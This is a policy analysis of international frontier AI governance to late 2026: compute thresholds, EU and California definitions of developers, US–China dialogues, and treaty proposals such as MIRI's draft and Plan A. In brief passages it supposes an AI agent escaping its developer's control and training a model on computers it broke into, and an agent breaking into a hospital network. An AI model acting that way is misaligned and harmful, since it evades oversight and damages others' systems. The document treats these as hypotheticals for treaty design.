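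Training compute is the most popular test because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is difficult to decide where to set the threshold. The EU's higher threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Belfield puts GPT-4, a 2023 model now far behind the frontier, at twice that, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 50 times the threshold. The Stack reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. A draft treaty against superintelligence sets its limits far below California's. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

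Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold. OpenAI's next major release, o1, gained much of its ability from extra training in reasoning and from using more compute each time it answered a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at programming. Post-training once accounted for about 1% of a model's training compute, but by mid-2025 observers put it at 10 to 20%.

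Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what should count as training compute, including whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data or run a failed experiment. The Commission's guidelines, published 11 days after their paper, answer some of these questions. If a developer generates 100 examples with a model and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data are public. Safety tests do not count, nor do failed experiments if the developer discards the results. The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by up to 30%. These rules are workable, but other regulators could choose different ones. A treaty would need to set the counting rules as well as the threshold, because otherwise two states with the same threshold might enforce different limits.

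Measured capability is closer to what governments worry about, but a test can be too narrow, as the American one is in covering only cyber capabilities. It can also come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to spot. If a treaty relies on a classified test, the other side cannot check the result. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades the US government has published the encryption key lengths that bring a product under its controls while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests it could do the same for AI by publishing a simple compute or capability screen, so that developers know when they face a review.

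Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, with the rules applying once a company's annual spending on AI research or compute passes a threshold. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change faster than regulators can define them. The approach would also cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. It suits domestic law better than a treaty, because a domestic regulator can audit a company's accounts, while a foreign government has to trust accounts that the rival state may have helped to write. Spending is also hard to compare between countries, since a dollar buys more research in some than in others.

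A foreign inspector can count chips more easily. At the rate used earlier, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year, so roughly 8,000 chips could reach California's threshold in a year. A treaty that covered everyone with 8,000 chips would include many organisations that have never trained a frontier model. That may be acceptable if the treaty only requires them to register and report, but a chip count would be a poor basis for prohibitions. Compute and chips are probably the best first tests for a treaty, which could then use capability to add developers that those tests miss.

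### A modified model under two laws

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own training, which would take 10,000 chips about two months at the same rate. Is the company now a developer?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For example, if the original model took 9 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵. A company that added 2 × 10²⁵, or 22% of the original, would normally not become the provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases where a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional.

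The result depends on whether the company knows the original model's training compute, which the first developer may not have published. The company could estimate it with a formula from the guidelines, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the estimate is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula fits only some kinds of model, and the company can get the number of parameters from the weights but not the amount of data. If it cannot reasonably learn or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the original is a systemic-risk model. The company has used six times that threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would then be a provider with the full set of systemic-risk duties, even though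 the model and the work are the same, but some of its paperwork would cover only the modification.

California's SB 53 adds the two amounts together, because it counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the result is a frontier model. It is less clear whether the company is a *frontier developer*. The definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the law's specifications. A literal reading excludes the company, which used only a fifth of the required amount. But the specifications include the original run, so a court could decide that the first developer's compute counts toward the company's total.

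The literal reading seems more natural, but it would leave California with a frontier model and no frontier developer, because the first developer stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ and the second used only 2 × 10²⁵, both below the threshold. Even on the broader reading, the heavier duties would apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue. In Europe, the first developer would remain responsible for the original model if it had placed that model on the EU market, but nobody would be separately responsible for the modified one.

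A treaty could close this gap by counting compute cumulatively and treating whoever pushes the total past the threshold as the developer. It would also have to address cases where several companies in turn each add slightly less than a third.

### How a state answers for a private company

Calling a company a developer in a treaty has no effect unless a state must answer for what the company does. The general rules on this are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under these rules, a company's act normally counts as the state's own only if the company exercises governmental authority, the state directs or controls the act, or the state later adopts the act as its own. Anthropic or DeepSeek training a model for commercial reasons would not normally meet any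 of these conditions.

Older treaties reach people and companies through states in two ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. The Outer Space Treaty (1967) goes further by making states responsible for their national activities in space even when a company carries them out, and requiring them to authorise and continually supervise those companies.

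If an American company secretly trained a model at ten times an agreed limit, the main question under the chemical weapons wording would be whether the United States had banned such training and enforced the ban. Under the space wording, the United States would also be responsible for the company's breach. The stricter space wording suits frontier AI because a government's failed attempt to stop a secret training run does little to help a rival country. Continuous supervision is also feasible because there are so few developers, and Belfield's proposed International AI Agency could check that supervision from outside.

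The United States would need new legislation to accept the stricter rule, because the Accord is voluntary and the June executive order does not provide for licensing. But the government can already act quickly against a single company. De Mooy writes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer of 2026.

### Hard cases

When a *distiller* trains a model on the outputs of a system that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the Commission does not count the compute used to train that system. It does count the compute used to generate the outputs if the data are not public, but the total could still be well below 10²⁵ FLOP. New York's legislature tried to solve this in the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. A treaty could use a similar rule and hold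 the distiller's home state responsible. The state where the original developer operates could be required to make that developer look for and block large-scale copying.

A *cloud company* does not become the provider under the EU's definition by renting chips to a developer. Hosting a finished model doesn't make it the provider either, because the Commission gives that role to whoever developed and uploaded the model. This definition is fair for safety testing, but a limit on training that used it would leave out the party that can see the chips running. Belfield proposes that cloud companies report large foreign computing jobs and give auditors anonymised usage records.

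When a developer rents chips abroad, it is also unclear which state should be answerable. For ByteDance's cluster in Norway, the Norwegian government can send inspectors to the building, China can discipline the company, and the United States can restrict the supply of chips. It is probably best to give the primary duty to the state where the chips are and a secondary duty to the developer's home state, so that neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other.

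A company that never releases its model could escape several of the current rules. China's Interim Measures do not apply to it. The US executive order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, but it schedules government access around a planned release. The EU counts internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A laboratory that used a model only for its own research could argue that neither condition applied. California's definition is better on this point because it depends on training. Since the strongest models may stay inside a company for months before release, a treaty should also start from training and make the state where training takes place answerable from the first day.

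In a *joint project*, several organisations may supply the compute. If three companies each contribute 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to one model, the total exceeds California's threshold, but no single company has used enough to meet the literal definition of a frontier developer. The Commission would usually treat the project's coordinator as the provider. A treaty would do better to count compute for each model and hold every participant's home state responsible for the whole run. Under the Outer Space Treaty, international organisations similarly share responsibility with their member states. The same principle could apply to the joint project that Belfield proposes.

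*Military programmes* are the simplest case for state responsibility, because an army's acts count as acts of the state. The same rule would usually cover a contractor that trains a model under military direction. Domestic definitions tend to leave these programmes out. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and California cannot regulate the federal armed forces. A test based on sales or revenue would miss them too. If a treaty limited commercial training but copied these exemptions, a government could move the same work to a military laboratory. To prevent this, the treaty's definition of a developer would have to include public bodies explicitly, though inspectors would find military sites far harder to enter.

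When *teams of AI agents* do the research, the organisation that runs them is still the developer, because an agent has no legal personality. A customer that hires another company's agents to build a model is probably the developer too. Under the EU's rules, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market is the provider.

Counting the compute is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a new model trained below the threshold should be covered if its owner used a much more efficient design discovered by a large model. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", but it has not said what happens when AI agents learn the lessons. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, so the agents' work might have to be included. A treaty could avoid this calculation by covering every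 general-purpose model a developer makes after first crossing the threshold.

An AI agent might also escape its developer's control and train a model on computers it had broken into. No company would have decided to train that model or put it on the market. A treaty covering this case would need obligations that do not depend on identifying a developer. For example, the state where the computers are located could have a duty to shut them down, and the original developer's home state could have a duty to warn others and help.

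## What have governments agreed so far?

No published agreement between governments limits how large or how capable an AI model may be. The broadest binding treaty on AI protects human rights and mostly doesn't cover research, and China has not signed it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI's risks and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but by early December neither had published any rules for using the channel. The table leaves out the White House Accord because no foreign government is part of it.

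| Instrument | Who is in it | Binding? | Limits frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | No |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries, including the US but not China, and the EU | No | No |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | Signed by at least 16 countries, including the US but not China, and the EU | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | No |
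| US–China understanding on nuclear weapons, 2024 | US, China | No | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | US, China | Apparently not | No |
| US–China understanding on military decisions, 2026 | US, China, by the American account | No written text | No |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Members of a UN weapons convention | Undecided | No |

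### Summit declarations and a human rights treaty

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders promised to cooperate on safety. A larger group of ministers agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, but they did not agree to stop development at those thresholds. China did not join either Seoul text. All of the texts from both summits are political declarations.

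The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, went further in September 2024, when it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and Britain, Canada and Japan have also signed, but signing does not make a country a party. The convention enters into force about three months after five states ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In mid-2026 it apparently still lacked those ratifications.

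Even in force, the convention would have little effect on frontier training. Its duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the same duties or to deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore not normally apply to a company in a member state that trained a model of any size and used it internally for months.

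Each state must assess for itself whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, which is the closest governments have come to a prohibition. This duty does not cover the training of more capable systems.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence on non-military AI but may not prescribe policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups that the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can set rules, but they might help a future treaty by giving smaller countries an independent account of the risks, since most of those countries can't test frontier models themselves.

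A month later, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa presented a global call for AI red lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed it, but it does not bind any government. The signatories asked for a strongly enforced international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. They did not choose the red lines, but their suggestions included bans on AI systems that copy themselves without human control and on the use of AI in nuclear warfare. With less than four weeks left, governments have not made such an agreement.

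Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, responded within days, telling the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

### The United States and China before September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, reported in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them. The Chinese delegation wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and it objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

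That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It concerns one use of AI, so either country could keep to it while training models of any size.

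The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration. Asia Society mainly blames their staffing, because the diplomats and security officials who ran the talks had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. The problem remains, since CAISI, which has the most experience in Washington of testing such models, cannot regulate anyone, and no agency in Beijing has clear power to evaluate frontier risks. This explanation is plausible, but new presidents often drop their predecessors' initiatives, so better staffing might not have saved the talks.

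AI came up again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *US can hold AI talks with China*. He said the talks were possible because the United States was in the lead. China listed the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had not issued a matching statement as of June.

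### The September agreement

Both governments put the dialogue in writing when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Their teams had already discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the visit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). That probably explains why both governments' texts mention a "next exchange".

The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together, and they match closely. Both set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026",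 while the Chinese government expected it "in November 2026".

The United States and China also differ on what to call the subject. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and announced that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording.

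Neither text looks legally binding, partly because the wording is so loose. Almost any meeting would satisfy a promise to exchange views.

The incident channel could be more useful, but the governments have not said when they would use it. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Stan, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. If an agent that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese hospital's network, that might be a national security threat or only an embarrassing accident. The published texts do not require Washington to report it, let alone by a deadline.

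Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963. The memorandum they signed had an annex specifying the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the teleprinters at each end. Nothing as specific has appeared for AI. The American and Chinese armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the published summary does not mention AI.

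### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue's aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them.

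Sharing test methods would go further than the Geneva talks, where the delegations mostly described their own policies. Two governments that measured a dangerous capability in the same way could later agree on how much of it to allow, though they might also share methods for years without agreeing on any limit.

It is unclear whether the exchange happened. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as upcoming and reported that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced a session or its results. Officials may have met in private. They may also count the 19 November meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue.

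The Chinese account of that meeting does not settle the question. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan, but it covers their relationship as a whole. Xinhua mentions neither the AI dialogue nor military AI.

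### The reported understanding on military decisions

Bessent described a more specific result the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, so the public evidence for it is mostly one American official's account. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with that account but much vaguer.

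Bessent's wording also leaves the scope open. In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved. If a general orders an attack and a drone then picks its own targets, a human helped launch the operation but may have had no part in the drone's decisions. The attack would satisfy this narrower version of the understanding but might break the broader one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

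On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. Some analysts doubt that much will follow. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen argues that Beijing's goal for this year's summits was to draw matters out and keep talking. Kuo was speaking about the whole US-China relationship, including trade, but the thin public record on AI fits that view.

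### What each government objects to

Trump's public position on AI changed considerably in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also called them a conspiracy to help China win the AI race, and at the September summit he was still reluctant to add guardrails in case the United States lost its lead. In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China.

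At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed watching. VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist", which would make the objection much broader. His remarks to Fox News after the summit fit the narrower version better. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

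Other American officials have also distinguished talks with China from global rules. Kratsios supported the September dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent does not think the dialogue changes the race. Frudd quotes him calling Chinese models dangerous and arguing that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. That is perhaps an argument for limiting what models may do, but it is also an argument against any limit on training that would let China catch up.

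China's government has different objections. ChinaTechNews reports that in September the leadership and state-backed media dismissed calls by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow frontier development as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. American chip controls are the obvious example of guarding, and a new US rule tightening them took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

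In official statements, China is more open to international cooperation than the US, but it has not offered in them to limit its own frontier training. In 2024 China wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, a role the Trump administration rejects. Talks between the two governments avoid that dispute for now, but it would return if they tried to extend an agreement to other countries.

### The pace of negotiation

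The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slow negotiations among many countries can be. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

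If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing about fivefold a year, it will be about 25 times greater by the end of the experts' two years. A treaty with a fixed compute threshold could be out of date before governments finished ratifying it.

The comparison somewhat understates the case for a small treaty. The weapons talks take place under a convention whose more than 120 members decide by consensus, so one unwilling state can hold up the rest. The United States and China had matching texts by September, only four months after the Beijing summit. But those texts committed them to little more than further talks, and came 28 months after their first dialogue in Geneva. Having only two parties has made it quicker to agree on a meeting, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a limit easier to negotiate.

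Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The German article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation among the expected topics, along with trade and Taiwan.

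## Could an agreement between the United States and China be enough?

An agreement between the United States and China could probably slow frontier AI for a year or two, but the two countries could not hold it back for decades by themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in "a couple of years". These are rough guesses from late 2025, but they help explain why people who agree about the danger propose such different treaties. An 18-month pause for safety work requires much less from other countries than a 30-year pause.

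### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They think developers are unlikely to learn how to control such a system before they build one, so their draft agreement would halt progress until developers have learned how, which could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement. They would then recruit as many other countries as possible by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use sanctions where those offers failed.

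The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither. The limit is far below the current frontier, as Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 500 times as much compute. Even DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training it again would be illegal, though people could keep using it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be worse than setting it too low.

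To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to find and monitor the world's AI chips. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would affect many universities and small companies, but not hobbyists. At the rate used earlier, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one. Someone with a cluster of legal size could therefore do some unapproved training, but could not train a model close to today's frontier.

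Limits on chips would weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that trend held, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4 in under six years, and a year-long run on 16 chips could do so in about seven. Progress also comes in jumps, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

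The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the monitoring, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Governments would track them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that the permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

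Tracking researchers and chips is the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse it. They argue that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence.

Members would begin enforcement against outsiders with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, they could move to diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then to other, unspecified means of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against breaches of arms control agreements. Governments have gone as far as using military force to stop a weapons programme, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

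Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. They also admit that the plan gives up the American lead, risks exposing secrets to inspectors, and leaves the chips in existence. A country that quit the agreement could quickly start using its chips again, whereas one that had destroyed its chips and factories might need a decade or more to rebuild.

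Their biggest worry is timing, and it has become more serious since they wrote. They wanted to stop before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was already driving faster progress across the industry. If so, the draft may be too weak, and it would be harder to win agreement for a version that also restricted the use of models.

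### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a detailed story. The group, known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. They declare their compute and let auditors into their data centres. They pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

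The MIRI draft restrains both chips and algorithms, but Plan A lets the countries keep building data centres and mainly restrains algorithms. That probably makes progress easier to follow, since a foreign government can count new data centres but cannot see a new idea. To restrain algorithms, Plan A requires researchers to make their ideas public, which gives each developer less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors will also get. AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, makes the same argument about safety research in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American law.

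Critics quickly pointed out a risk of openness. In the online discussion of Plan A, one reader predicted that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted secrecy rules like those for nuclear weapons research, with each country's officials constantly present in the other's laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

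Another participant raised a problem with the secrecy proposal that seems more serious. If officials from both countries watched every laboratory, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm discovered there, and each could then run it in secret on a small number of chips. Only fear of the technology would stop them. MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent the discovery, but the same problem would arise if the ban failed. A two-country agreement can therefore last only as long as advanced AI requires large amounts of compute.

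Some participants wanted to reverse Plan A's priorities by restricting the supply of compute and letting algorithms improve. One of them thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo counted it among about five plans that compete with the published one. He also said that Plan S, the scenario's name for a much longer halt like MIRI's, might be better than Plan A. The two groups are closer than their documents suggest, and they differ mainly in how long they think a deal could last. One reader summarized Plan A as assuming that the treaty will eventually collapse, so a delay helps only if alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) gains on capabilities in the meantime.

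### Smaller first steps

Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026, and the Institute for Progress later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not specify a speed, a threshold or a date, and they did not ask any company to slow down while others build the tools. This vagueness probably helped the statement attract signatures, because people can support developing a way to slow AI development without agreeing on when to use it. For example, mtslive opposes an immediate global slowdown but sees a strong case for preparing the means to carry one out.

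Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposes three steps. In the first, outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that this would require an exemption from American antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from making such agreements.

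In the third step, the United States and other democracies try to negotiate with authoritarian governments. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei considers this limit barely possible and compares it with SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles in the 1970s.

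The New Indian Express points out an obvious weakness in the comparison with SALT. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. The lowest level avoids some of this difficulty because both governments already have reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, but it would also do the least to slow AI.

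Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training, and thinks even one or two extra years before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, notes that the follow-up rarely mentions international coordination and quotes Amodei calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The full pause at the top of the September list therefore looks more like a theoretical end point than something Amodei expects to negotiate.

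*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on Albert Wenger's blog Continuations, proposes a cruder plan in which the two countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. The reasoning is that self-improving AI depends on huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. Outsiders could check compliance more easily under this plan, because power use is much easier to estimate than the purpose of a computing job. But the limit would also restrict ordinary uses of AI, and it would not stop developers from switching existing chips from serving customers to research.

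The Institute for Progress wants governments to prepare without committing to any limit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. If pacing became necessary, they would first define the point at which automated AI research poses severe risks. Companies that passed that point would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They warn that pacing will be impossible unless preparation starts now. They also recommend that the US government use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify an agreement.

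Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* proposed a similar plan for the September talks, in which the two governments would agree on definitions of urgent safety concerns and share research. Either plan would fit within the loose terms that Washington and Beijing have already accepted. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in operation. The two governments could hardly negotiate a limit on the pace of AI development without agreeing on what to measure.

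### Why China might refuse

Several of these plans would preserve the current order, with American companies first and Chinese companies some months behind. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's access, and use that threat to get a deal that binds both sides. A year and a half earlier, after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that Chinese progress made collaboration the rational American response. They still want a deal, but they now think Washington will have to apply pressure to get one.

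China's second place would be hard to negotiate away because the two countries would want different limits on growth. The leading American developers have about 16 times the compute of the leading Chinese ones. If a treaty let both sides grow by the same percentage, the ratio would stay at 16 to 1. If it let each side add the same amount, say four times what China has now, the ratio would fall to 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. China would prefer the second rule and the United States the first, and they would have to settle this question to agree on a limit on new gigawatts. MIRI's fixed ceiling would go further than either rule by holding both countries to the same size of training run, which is one reason the United States would lose its lead under it.

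The threat to restrict China's access to chips has some force because Chinese developers rely heavily on American chips, many of them rented abroad. But it can lead to an agreement only if the United States would ease its restrictions, or hold back new ones, in return. If China faces the same controls whether or not it agrees to slow down, they give it no reason to agree. Washington has so far tightened its chip controls without offering to trade them for Chinese restraint. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead.

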